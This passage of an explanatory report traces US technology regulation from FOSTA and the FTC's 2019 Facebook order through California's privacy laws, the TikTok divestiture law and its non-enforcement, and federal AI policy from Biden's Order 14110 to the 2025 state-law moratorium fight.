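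Republicans and Democrats agreed more in their complaints about monopoly and privacy. Some Republicans wanted tougher antitrust enforcement, and the Trump administration sued Google in October 2020. But Republicans who disliked Google's influence on speech did not necessarily want a stronger federal regulator or more lawsuits against business. Shared hostility to "Big Tech" did not mean that 60 senators would vote for the same policy.

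### FOSTA

Congress changed Section 230 once in these years. President Trump signed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, on April 11, 2018. According to Reason (2021), the law made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, and it removed Section 230's protection against civil sex-trafficking claims and certain state prosecutions. The House passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. The New Republic lists Trump and then-Senator Kamala Harris among its supporters.

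The techlash helped the bill but didn't start it. State attorneys general had wanted the change for years, and the immediate target was Backpage, a classified-ads site that had used Section 230 to defeat lawsuits from trafficking victims. Technology companies opposed the bill at first. Their main trade group accepted an amended version on November 3, 2017, two days after lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter had finished testifying to Congress about Russia. The hearings came at a bad time for companies trying to defend their immunity in a dispute about child trafficking.

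FOSTA's results were poor by its own standard. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review the law required from GAO, Congress's audit office, identified at least 11 federal criminal cases brought from 2014 through 2020 against people who controlled such platforms. Prosecutors used FOSTA's new crime in only one, and by March 2021 no victim had received damages under that part of the law. Officials told the auditors that the statute was new and that older ones worked well. The seizure of Backpage five days before FOSTA became law supports the second point. A GAO director told Filter that it might still be too early to call the law useless.

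Sites changed their behavior anyway. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote because it could not risk liability for what a few users might post. According to the GAO, many platforms moved abroad, and investigators found it harder to collect tips and evidence. OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* points out that FOSTA and the Backpage seizure came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on the market. Brookings cites studies suggesting that the loss of these sites pushed some sex workers into more dangerous work on the street.

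FOSTA also shows a limit to the theory of platform power. Lawmakers restricted services that people used every day, but sex workers and their clients were never likely to call their senators in large numbers the way Wikipedia's readers had.

### The $5 billion Facebook order

The FTC opened an investigation of Facebook within days of the Cambridge Analytica reports. In July 2019 it announced a settlement with a $5 billion penalty, which it described as almost 20 times the largest privacy or data security penalty previously imposed anywhere.

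The scandal put pressure on the FTC to act, but the agency could demand $5 billion in 2019 only because Facebook, unlike the hypothetical Marlow, was already under an order, from a 2012 settlement that few voters had noticed. The maximum penalty at the time was $42,530 per violation of an order, according to Chopra, so $5 billion equals the maximum penalty for about 118,000 violations.

A federal judge approved the new order in April 2020, and it runs for 20 years. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and keep closer control of outside apps. An independent committee of the board oversees this privacy program, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot fire its members or the compliance officers. Zuckerberg must also certify compliance to the FTC every quarter, and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Beyond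 these procedures, the order bars Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if people gave them for security, and requires it to get express consent before using facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told users.

The commission's three Republicans voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that the order let Facebook decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented the decision. The previous order had relied on the same sort of supervision, and Facebook violated that order while an outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, was checking its compliance. Chopra also thought $5 billion was probably less than Facebook stood to lose in court, and noted that the majority had cited no estimate of Facebook's illegal gains. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, and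 MIT Technology Review reported that its share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She called the settlement's release of claims against them "unjustified by our investigation" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). The release was broad, covering every consumer-protection claim under Section 5 that the FTC knew of before June 12, 2019, including matters unrelated to the case (Consumer Federation of America, 2019).

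Commissioner Christine Wilson, a Republican, answered in Insurance Journal (2019) that the executive sign-offs were already focusing the attention of managers and employees. The dissenters had the better argument about the order's purpose, though Wilson may well be right about the sign-offs, and a lawsuit could have taken years and achieved less. Users were angry about how much Facebook knew about them and whom it shared that information with. The order is binding, but it mostly regulates how carefully Facebook documents its decisions about collecting and sharing data, and it places only a few limits on the company's business.

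### California's privacy law, step by step

The strongest American privacy law of the period grew out of a conversation at a party. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters approve Prop. 24, ushering in new rules for online privacy* (2020), Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco Bay Area property developer, met a Google engineer in 2017 who explained how advertisers tracked people online. Mactaggart decided to write a ballot initiative, a proposed law that Californians can vote on directly if enough of them sign a petition.

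Legislators could have acted first by passing AB 375, a privacy bill already before them, but they did not. BakerHostetler's *California Legislature Working Feverishly To Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) describes the bill's original purpose as regulating internet providers after the federal government dropped a privacy rule for them. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) shows that the state Senate moved the bill to the inactive file in September 2017, where it stayed for nine months.

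Mactaggart could go around the legislature because he was rich. He gave $3 million to the 2018 campaign, of which $1.63 million paid for collecting signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018) reports that the campaign gathered about 625,000 signatures, almost twice the number it needed. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the opposition.

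In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke and as Zuckerberg finished testifying to Congress, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against California's privacy ballot initiative. The scandal had made it embarrassing to spend money against a privacy law, but CalMatters (2018) reported that Facebook still opposed the measure and had not asked for its $200,000 back.

The deadline for withdrawing the initiative forced a decision. Fox and Hounds Daily's *The Legislature Nose-to-Nose with Ballot Initiatives* (2018) explains that a 2014 state law let sponsors withdraw an initiative until 131 days before the election, which in 2018 meant June 28. Mactaggart offered to withdraw if the governor had signed an acceptable bill by then. On June 21, legislators took AB 375 off the inactive file and replaced its contents with a version of the initiative. JD Supra's *CA Legislative Compromise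 to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) notes that the text had to be public for 72 hours before they could act on it, so they had to move fast. On June 28 the Senate passed the bill 36–0, the Assembly passed it 73–0, Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

Unanimous votes suggest enthusiasm, but each side was mainly avoiding something worse:

- Legislators would have needed 70% of both houses to amend the initiative once voters had passed it, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*. They could change their own law by a simple majority, and it would not take effect until 2020.
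- The industry's trade group disliked the bill. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week* (2018) quotes its explanation that it would not block AB 375 because it headed off "the even worse ballot initiative".
- Mactaggart got a certain law in June and avoided an expensive campaign that the companies might have won in November.

Henry Stern, a state senator, told a committee that "this initiative put us in a spot", as Sumagaysay (2018), in *Privacy In California*, reported.

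The result, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), gives residents the right to learn what data a company holds about them, have it deleted, and stop its sale. IAPP (2018) lists fines of up to $7,500 per violation if a company fails to fix a problem within 30 days. The compromise weakened enforcement. The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) describes an initiative that consumers, whistleblowers and public agencies could have enforced. Under the CCPA, consumers can sue only over certain data breaches, and the attorney general enforces the rest. Manatt's *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) adds that the bill softened the statutory penalties and dropped a requirement to minimize data collection.

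Industry groups soon returned to the legislature, which could now weaken the law by a simple majority. The Los Angeles Times reports that they repeatedly pushed bills to undermine the act during 2019, and that the attorney general's office admitted it lacked the staff to enforce it properly. Mactaggart spent about $5 million on another ballot initiative, Proposition 24, while its opponents raised $45,000. Voters approved it in November 2020 with 56.23% of the vote.

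| | Initiative withdrawn in 2018 | CCPA, 2018 | Proposition 24, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rights | Learn what companies collect and sell; stop the sale | Adds deletion | Adds correction and limits on sharing and on the use of sensitive data |
| Enforcers | Consumers, whistleblowers and public agencies | Attorney general; consumers for some data breaches | A new privacy agency and the attorney general; consumers for some data breaches |
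| Changes by the legislature | 70% of both houses | Simple majority | Simple majority, but only to strengthen privacy |

Proposition 24, in the last row, may matter most. *California's Proposition 24*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, explains that the measure set a minimum level of privacy protection that legislators could not lower. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020) adds that it gave the new agency at least $10 million a year and abolished the 30-day grace period before penalties.

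It also exempted some smaller businesses by raising one threshold for coverage from 50,000 consumers, households or devices to 100,000 consumers or households. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the measure partly because companies could still charge more to people who opted out of data sharing. Opponents argued in the California Secretary of State's voter guide that technology companies had helped to write the measure. Mary Stone Ross, Mactaggart's partner in 2018, also opposed it.

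Public anger clearly contributed, but mostly by making the threat of a November vote credible. Mactaggart had started the initiative before the scandal and paid for the signatures. The legislature acted because it had a deadline and would face consequences for missing it. Congress almost never faces that pressure, since the Constitution doesn't provide for national ballot initiatives.

### What Washington left undone

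California's law should have made a federal one easier to pass. Dozens of chief executives asked Congress for a national privacy law in 2019, mainly to avoid following a different law in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Historic Facebook Settlement Criticized for Ineffectiveness; FTC Calls For Federal Privacy Law* (2019) reports that the FTC also asked for one the day it announced the Facebook settlement.

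The parties agreed on much of what a federal privacy law should contain. In late 2019, the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and its top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, made separate proposals that would both have let people see and delete their data. Cantwell's would have kept stronger state laws and let individuals sue, while Wicker's would have preempted state laws and left enforcement to officials. Companies wanted a federal law mainly because it could preempt state laws. Many Democrats saw preemption as a reason to prefer no federal law, because it would have replaced California's law. Neither proposal reached a floor vote.

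Nicole Ozer, who as an ACLU lawyer had attacked the CCPA as too weak on the night it passed, has since argued that American privacy law has relied for five decades on procedural safeguards to counter the growing power of computers (Ozer 2025). The Facebook order fits that description well. Proposition 24 is a weaker example because it lets people forbid certain uses of their data, although they have to request this.

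Efforts to reform Section 230 failed, as might be expected given the disagreements among their supporters. Members of Congress introduced dozens of bills, but the Congressional Research Service found in 2024 that none had passed since FOSTA.

On May 26, 2020, Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two of President Trump's posts about mail-in voting. Two days later, Trump signed an executive order on "preventing online censorship". In it, he directed the Commerce Department to ask the Federal Communications Commission for a rule narrowing Section 230, directed the Justice Department to draft legislation, and ordered a review of federal spending on online advertising. The order imposed no duty on Twitter. The commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, said in October that the commission would write a rule, but it never adopted one.

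In December, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Large majorities in both chambers of Congress, including many Republicans, voted to override the veto. President Biden, who had also called for repealing Section 230, revoked the order in May 2021.

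## The Biden administration, 2021–2024

When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, antitrust cases against Google and Facebook were already in court, and Democrats narrowly controlled both chambers of Congress. Biden put some of the technology companies' best-known critics in charge of competition policy. Even so, the only major law Congress passed against a large online platform in the next four years targeted TikTok, and lawmakers' main motive was fear of China.

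### The new antitrust school

Since the late 1970s, American courts had mostly judged mergers and monopolies by their effect on consumers, above all on prices. That standard suited companies whose services were free or cheap. In a 2017 article on Amazon, Lina Khan, then a law student, argued that the standard did not account for how the company had grown. Investors accepted years without large profits, so Amazon could keep prices too low for competitors to survive. Many of those competitors also had to sell through Amazon's marketplace, where the company could see which products did well and offer its own versions.

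Khan's school of thought took the name New Brandeis, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who saw concentrated private power as a danger to democracy. Its opponents replied that courts can at least measure prices, and that without a price standard, enforcers might protect weak competitors at shoppers' expense.

Tim Wu, a law professor of the same school, joined the White House in March 2021. In June the Senate confirmed Khan to the FTC by 69 to 28, with 21 Republicans in favor, and Biden made her chair. Jonathan Kanter, a lawyer who had represented critics of Google, took over the Justice Department's antitrust division in November after the Senate confirmed him by 68 to 29. Confirmations needed only a simple majority and didn't commit senators to any particular rule, so the parties could confirm critics of the companies together while disagreeing about almost everything else.

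Biden signed an executive order on competition in July 2021. The Benton Institute's *Executive Order on Promoting Competition in the American Economy* counts 72 initiatives in it, across more than a dozen agencies. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (2021), accuses "a small number of dominant internet platforms" of shutting out new competitors and gathering intimate personal information. But it did not immediately impose any new duties on companies. The FTC is an independent agency, and the order only "encouraged" its chair to consider rules on data collection, online marketplaces, repairs and non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a competitor.

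The FTC did go on to write rules, with mixed results in court.

| FTC rule | Adopted | Main requirement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | December 2023 | Dealers must state the full price and get consent for extra charges | An appeals court struck it down in January 2025 because the FTC had skipped an early public notice |
| Impersonation | February 2024 | Nobody may pose as a government agency or a business | Took effect in April 2024 |
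| Non-compete clauses | April 2024 | Employers may not use them for most workers | A Texas judge struck it down in August 2024, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it; the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025 |
| Fake reviews | August 2024 | Businesses may not buy or sell them | Took effect in October 2024 |
| Subscriptions | October 2024 | Canceling must be as easy as signing up | An appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had left out a preliminary analysis of costs |
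| Hidden fees | December 2024 | Sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging must show the full price | Took effect in May 2025 |
| Children's privacy | January 2025 | Sites need a parent's separate consent to share a child's data with most outside companies | Took effect in June 2025 |

The rules that took effect deal mostly with fraud and misleading prices. None of them limits how a dominant platform may treat its competitors, and only the last does much about data. In August 2022 the FTC asked for comments on possible rules against "commercial surveillance", but it never proposed any. This was the closest it came to addressing what had angered people about Facebook. That left the antitrust lawsuits, which could take years, and Congress.

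### Three bills that never reached a final vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act was the main attempt to limit the platforms' market power. The House Judiciary Committee advanced an early version in June 2021, along with five other competition bills. O'Leary, Perrelli and colleagues, in *The Biden White House Ramps up Antitrust Enforcement and Reform*, expected Washington's interest in competition to intensify before the 2022 midterms. The Senate version, from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Chuck Grassley, would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products in ways that materially harmed competition. Amazon, for example, might have had to stop listing its own batteries above a competitor's just because they were its own. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6 in January 2022.

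The chief executives of Apple and Google lobbied senators personally, and industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising. Some of their warnings were about Amazon Prime, which millions of voters used and liked. In June, four Democratic senators asked for an explicit exception for content moderation. The bill also banned platforms from applying their terms of service in a discriminatory way, and the four feared that a Republican attorney general could use this against a company for removing hate speech. Adding the exception would probably have lost the bill Republican votes, since some of its Republican supporters disliked content moderation as much as monopoly.

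Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told donors in July that the bill did not have 60 votes, but its sponsors insisted that it did. Schumer never held a vote, so no senator had to go on record and nobody can check who was right. Two smaller bills from the House package became law that December as part of a large spending bill. One raised the fees for reviewing the biggest mergers, and the other let states keep their antitrust cases in the courts where they had filed them.

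The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to settling the dispute that had blocked a privacy law in 2019. Democrats accepted preemption of most state privacy laws, and Republicans accepted a limited right for individuals to sue. The bill would also have let companies collect only the data they needed for a list of permitted purposes, which went further than asking users to click a consent form. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2.

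Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said in September that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had. California's Proposition 24 prevented state legislators from lowering those protections, but Congress could still override them. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak. The bill never reached the House floor. Cantwell backed a successor bill in 2024, but House Republican leaders objected, partly because it included a right to sue. The House committee canceled its vote minutes before the meeting.

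A scandal at Facebook helped build support for the Kids Online Safety Act. In 2021 the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released internal documents, including research on how Instagram worsened some teenage girls' feelings about their bodies. Parents whose children had died after bullying, extortion or drug sales on social media then lobbied for the bill in person. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care that features such as autoplay and recommendations did not contribute to harms like eating disorders and sexual exploitation of minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, together with an update of the children's privacy law.

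The American Civil Liberties Union warned that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful posts about sexuality or mental health. Some House Republicans feared that a Democratic administration would use the same duty against conservative speech. A House committee approved a modified version of the bill in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson did not bring it to the floor, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

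### What stopped them

Leaders' control of floor time is the immediate cause in all three cases, but it doesn't explain why Schumer, Pelosi and Johnson used it in the same way despite their different parties and interests.

Lobbying best explains the failure of the first bill. Four of the richest companies in the world opposed it and ran advertisements warning users about what they might lose. Lobbying does not explain the privacy bill's failure well, because many companies wanted a national law that would replace California's. It partly explains the failure of the children's bill, which Meta and Google lobbied against but Microsoft, Snap and X supported.

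Opponents could also attack the privacy bill over preemption and the other two over speech. The speech dispute revived the old disagreement over Section 230 in a new form, with each party imagining what the other would do with the same power. A floor vote would have forced leaders to expose these divisions among their own members. The issue's low salience with voters probably decided the matter. A leader who shelved a technology bill upset its sponsors and a few determined families, but had little reason to fear losing seats over it.

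The response to Haugen's documents fits poorly with the theory that scandals produce rules quickly or not at all. Three years later, no federal law had followed, but the bill was still gaining votes, so attention had not faded as it would under the theory.

### Why the TikTok law passed in seven weeks

TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had more than 170 million American users. It should have been one of the hardest services in the country to restrict, according to the theory of platform power.

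The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts how two presidents first tried to address concerns about TikTok without Congress. In August 2020 Trump used an emergency-powers statute to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded the statute. He separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's U.S. operations. The Biden administration put that dispute on hold and spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating security safeguards, which officials ultimately judged inadequate. Chinese law requires companies such as ByteDance to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials feared that Beijing could collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023) reported that momentum for a ban was growing by the time TikTok's chief executive, Shou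 Zi Chew, appeared before the committee in March 2023.

Members introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. Two days later TikTok sent its users an alert urging them to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. The committee voted for the bill that afternoon, 50 to 0. Some members saw the calls, many from teenagers, as a demonstration of the influence they were worried about. The House passed the bill 352 to 65 on March 13. In April House leaders attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Both chambers passed the package, and Biden signed it on April 24.

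It worked as follows:

1. The law made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States. This put the duty mainly on app stores and hosting companies.
2. A violation could cost up to $5,000 for each user who reached the app as a result. For 170 million users, that comes to $850 billion.
3. The ban would start after 270 days, on January 19, 2025. A president could extend the deadline once, by no more than 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress.
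4. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The president had to determine that no foreign adversary controlled the app any longer, and that its American operation would not cooperate with ByteDance on data sharing or on running the recommendation algorithm.

Public anger had little to do with the passage of the TikTok law. Support for a ban fell from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The law passed because classified briefings had persuaded leaders of both parties, and because Congress attached it to a foreign aid package, which helped it avoid the usual delays in the Senate. It also avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped the other bills. Preemption was not in dispute, and the law singled out one foreign-owned app, although the penalties fell on the companies that distributed and hosted it. Meta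 and Google stood to gain from the loss of a competitor.

The Supreme Court rejected the First Amendment objection 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. TikTok and a group of its users had argued that the law silenced them. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They concluded that the law did not target speech for its content, because it was about who controlled the platform and its users' data. A content-neutral law faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices found that the law met this test because it was meant to prevent China from collecting the data of 170 million people. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and a similar law against an American company could not rely on the same reasoning.

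### A binding law that a president would not enforce

The ruling came on January 17, 2025. TikTok went dark for American users the next evening and returned within a day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. Trump had tried to ban the app in 2020 but now credited it with winning over young voters. On January 20 he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He postponed enforcement four more times, most recently on September 25, when he moved the deadline to January 23, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *TikTok completes US spinoff to keep app online* (2026). The postponements ran for about a year, although Congress had allowed only one extension of 90 days.

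The companies needed more than an order, because the government normally has five years to sue for civil penalties and a later president might do so. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February, when they restored it after the attorney general wrote to them. Letters later released under a freedom of information request went to ten companies, according to a list by Rozenshtein, a law professor. Besides Apple and Google, the recipients included Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Department of Justice told Google that it could keep serving TikTok "without incurring any legal liability" and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for the periods in question. It also pointed out that only the attorney general could enforce the law.

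Prosecutors often decide not to bring a case, and presidents of both parties have delayed parts of laws they found inconvenient, but these letters went further. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* argues that they claimed a "dispensing" power, meaning a power to make illegal conduct legal, and that they tried to bind later administrations. By the same reasoning, it says, a president could set aside hundreds of statutes that touch on foreign relations or national security. That objection seems right. A promise of restraint alone would have left the companies exposed to a future lawsuit, and they evidently did not think that was enough.

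On paper, the TikTok ban was stronger than anything else from the techlash. It imposed a statutory duty with an enormous penalty, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*, nonetheless described it as effectively nullified within a month. Its weakness was that only the U.S. attorney general, who works for the president, could enforce it. If state attorneys general or private citizens had been able to sue under it, Trump's orders would not have protected Apple or Google.

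The threat of enforcement still had some effect. ByteDance had resisted selling TikTok's American business since 2020, but it gave up control on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the new joint venture, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly its annual advertising revenue, so ByteDance does not seem to have sold freely.

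It is unclear whether the sale meets the law's conditions. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the joint venture, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The joint venture also licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, while the law forbids "any cooperation" on operating such an algorithm. The president, who had helped arrange the deal, had the authority to decide whether it complied, and he approved it.

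Congress has had trouble finding out more. ByteDance has disclosed few details, as Rozen (2026) noted in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* when a House committee scheduled a hearing for September 15. TikTok withdrew from the hearing, and Kommersant (2026) reports in *The Information* that company representatives are now due at a public round table on December 15. The Justice Department decided in July 2026 that federal employees could download TikTok on government devices again, Combs (2026) reported in *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*. Congress had banned the app from those devices in 2022 and had not repealed the ban. Masnick, Bode and Gellis argue in *bytedance* that the plain words of the 2022 law still cover the app.

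The result is mixed for the theory of platform power. TikTok's users could not stop Congress from passing the law, but there were so many of them that a president had a good reason not to enforce it.

### AI after ChatGPT: promises first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI executives and researchers were warning publicly that the technology could become dangerous. The White House started with pledges, which did not need a vote in Congress. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief copy a model. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

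The promises had no deadlines, penalties or inspector. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies earned, on average, a little over half the available points, and they scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%. A company could be doing more than it disclosed, especially on security, but in that case the public could not tell whether it was keeping its promises.

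### The reporting duty in Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, ran to more than a hundred pages in its first published form. Most of it instructed federal agencies. The policy tracker AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying primarily to government. Its direct demand on companies was in Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups.

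Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if it had fast connections between its machines and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to train a model that reached 10^26 operations.

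The order's reporting requirement was binding on companies because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from businesses about their capacity to supply the national defense. Willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Critics thought the administration was stretching the act. The Mercatus Center contrasted the act's purpose, national defense, with the order's concern about wider social harms such as discrimination and lost jobs. The objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against Section 4.2, which covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and theft of model weights. Still, the act's drafters were thinking of steel and aircraft, and no court ruled on whether the act could authorize a permanent reporting requirement for software companies.

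Section 4.2 of the order required developers to report the results of safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, a company had to report the results of whatever relevant tests it had run, so one that had run none would have had little to report. The section did not let officials delay or block a release. People often remember the duty as stricter than this. PPC Land, for instance, describes the order as having required developers to conduct safety tests before release.

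The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules, under a different emergency statute, requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce published that proposal in January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed a separate rule requiring AI developers to report quarterly, but it never finalized either one.

### The AI Safety Institute and the Senate's forums

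The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes measurement standards and cannot punish anyone. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies could have refused to take part. Congress had not established the institute in law, so its existence depended on the administration.

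Schumer meanwhile tried to prepare the Senate for legislation. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed forums with executives, researchers, labor leaders and civil rights groups. At the first, he asked the attendees, who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both objected to letting industry leaders advise senators in private.

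In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap recommending that federal spending on AI research rise to at least $32 billion a year. On most questions of regulation, they asked the Senate's committees to consider writing bills. Some committees did, and in July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but neither chamber passed it. As with the show of hands, people agreed that somebody should regulate AI but not on a particular duty to impose. States were moving faster. Colorado enacted a broad AI law that May, while California's legislature was debating a safety bill, SB 1047.

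### How much oversight this was

Supporters of the administration's approach can point to real achievements. In 2022, the government had almost no information about frontier models. By 2024, the law required developers to report their training runs and security measures to the government, and a federal office had tested unreleased models. Officials did not yet know what to regulate, so collecting information was a reasonable place to start, and a detailed statute from 2023 might have become outdated. The order also showed that an administration could create a binding duty for AI companies in months, without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

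Skeptics have the better case on what the duty did. A company could obey it fully and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The threshold of 10^26 operations was also well above existing models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of that, so at first the requirement mostly covered plans for future training. Even the maximum fine was trivial for companies spending billions of dollars.

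The duty was also easy to undo. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Repealing a finished agency rule would have taken longer. Voluntary testing outlasted the binding duty, and in 2026 the government was still testing unreleased models by agreement with their developers, through a process that began under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

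## Repeal of federal AI rules and the attempts to block state laws, 2025–2026

After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, his administration spent much of the next two years trying to stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI companies. It pursued this through Congress, the courts and federal grants.

### Investors against populists

Technology investors had helped elect Trump. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him in July 2024 and later said meetings with Biden officials about AI had alarmed him. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, hosted a fundraiser and became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Brookings noted that many chief executives traveled with Trump to the Middle East in May 2025 and returned with multibillion-dollar contracts.

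Another part of Trump's coalition distrusted these investors. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, attacked them on a podcast popular with Republican activists. Senator Josh Hawley and several Republican governors saw AI companies as a threat to children and jobs, and as successors to the platforms they accused of censoring conservatives. The investors had more influence over White House appointments and orders, but their populist opponents had allies in the Senate and statehouses.

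The populists were not sure they wanted a powerful federal regulator either. The Blaze's *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* (2026) argued that government should stop AI companies from harming people, but warned that Democrats might one day use the same power to block models over "misinformation".

### What the repeal changed in law

Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed Order 14179, which directed agencies to find and undo actions taken under the earlier order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies, including building data centers faster and testing models for national security risks. Another was to consider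 a state's AI rules when awarding it federal money.

The speech had no legal effect, and the plan bound no company. The changes that did affect companies' duties were narrower:

- Order 14110's reporting duty for AI developers ended.
- In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule, days before companies had to comply, that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to many countries.
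- In December the FTC, citing the Action Plan, canceled a year-old consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.
- Companies that sell to the government faced a new condition. A July order barred agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes it.

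The Rytr case shows that a consent order may not last its usual 20-year term. Otherwise, the laws on consumer protection, discrimination, children's privacy and product liability still applied to AI companies, as did state AI laws, which the industry now most wanted to stop.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to their party's budget bill that would have barred states and towns for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. It exempted general laws, such as those against fraud, and included no federal rules to replace the blocked ones. Putting the provision in the budget bill avoided the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she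 had.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would qualify as a budget measure. Bullock explains that under the final drafts, a state would have risked its broadband funding only if it accepted a share of $500 million in new money. A state that wanted to keep enforcing its AI laws could have turned down the new money.

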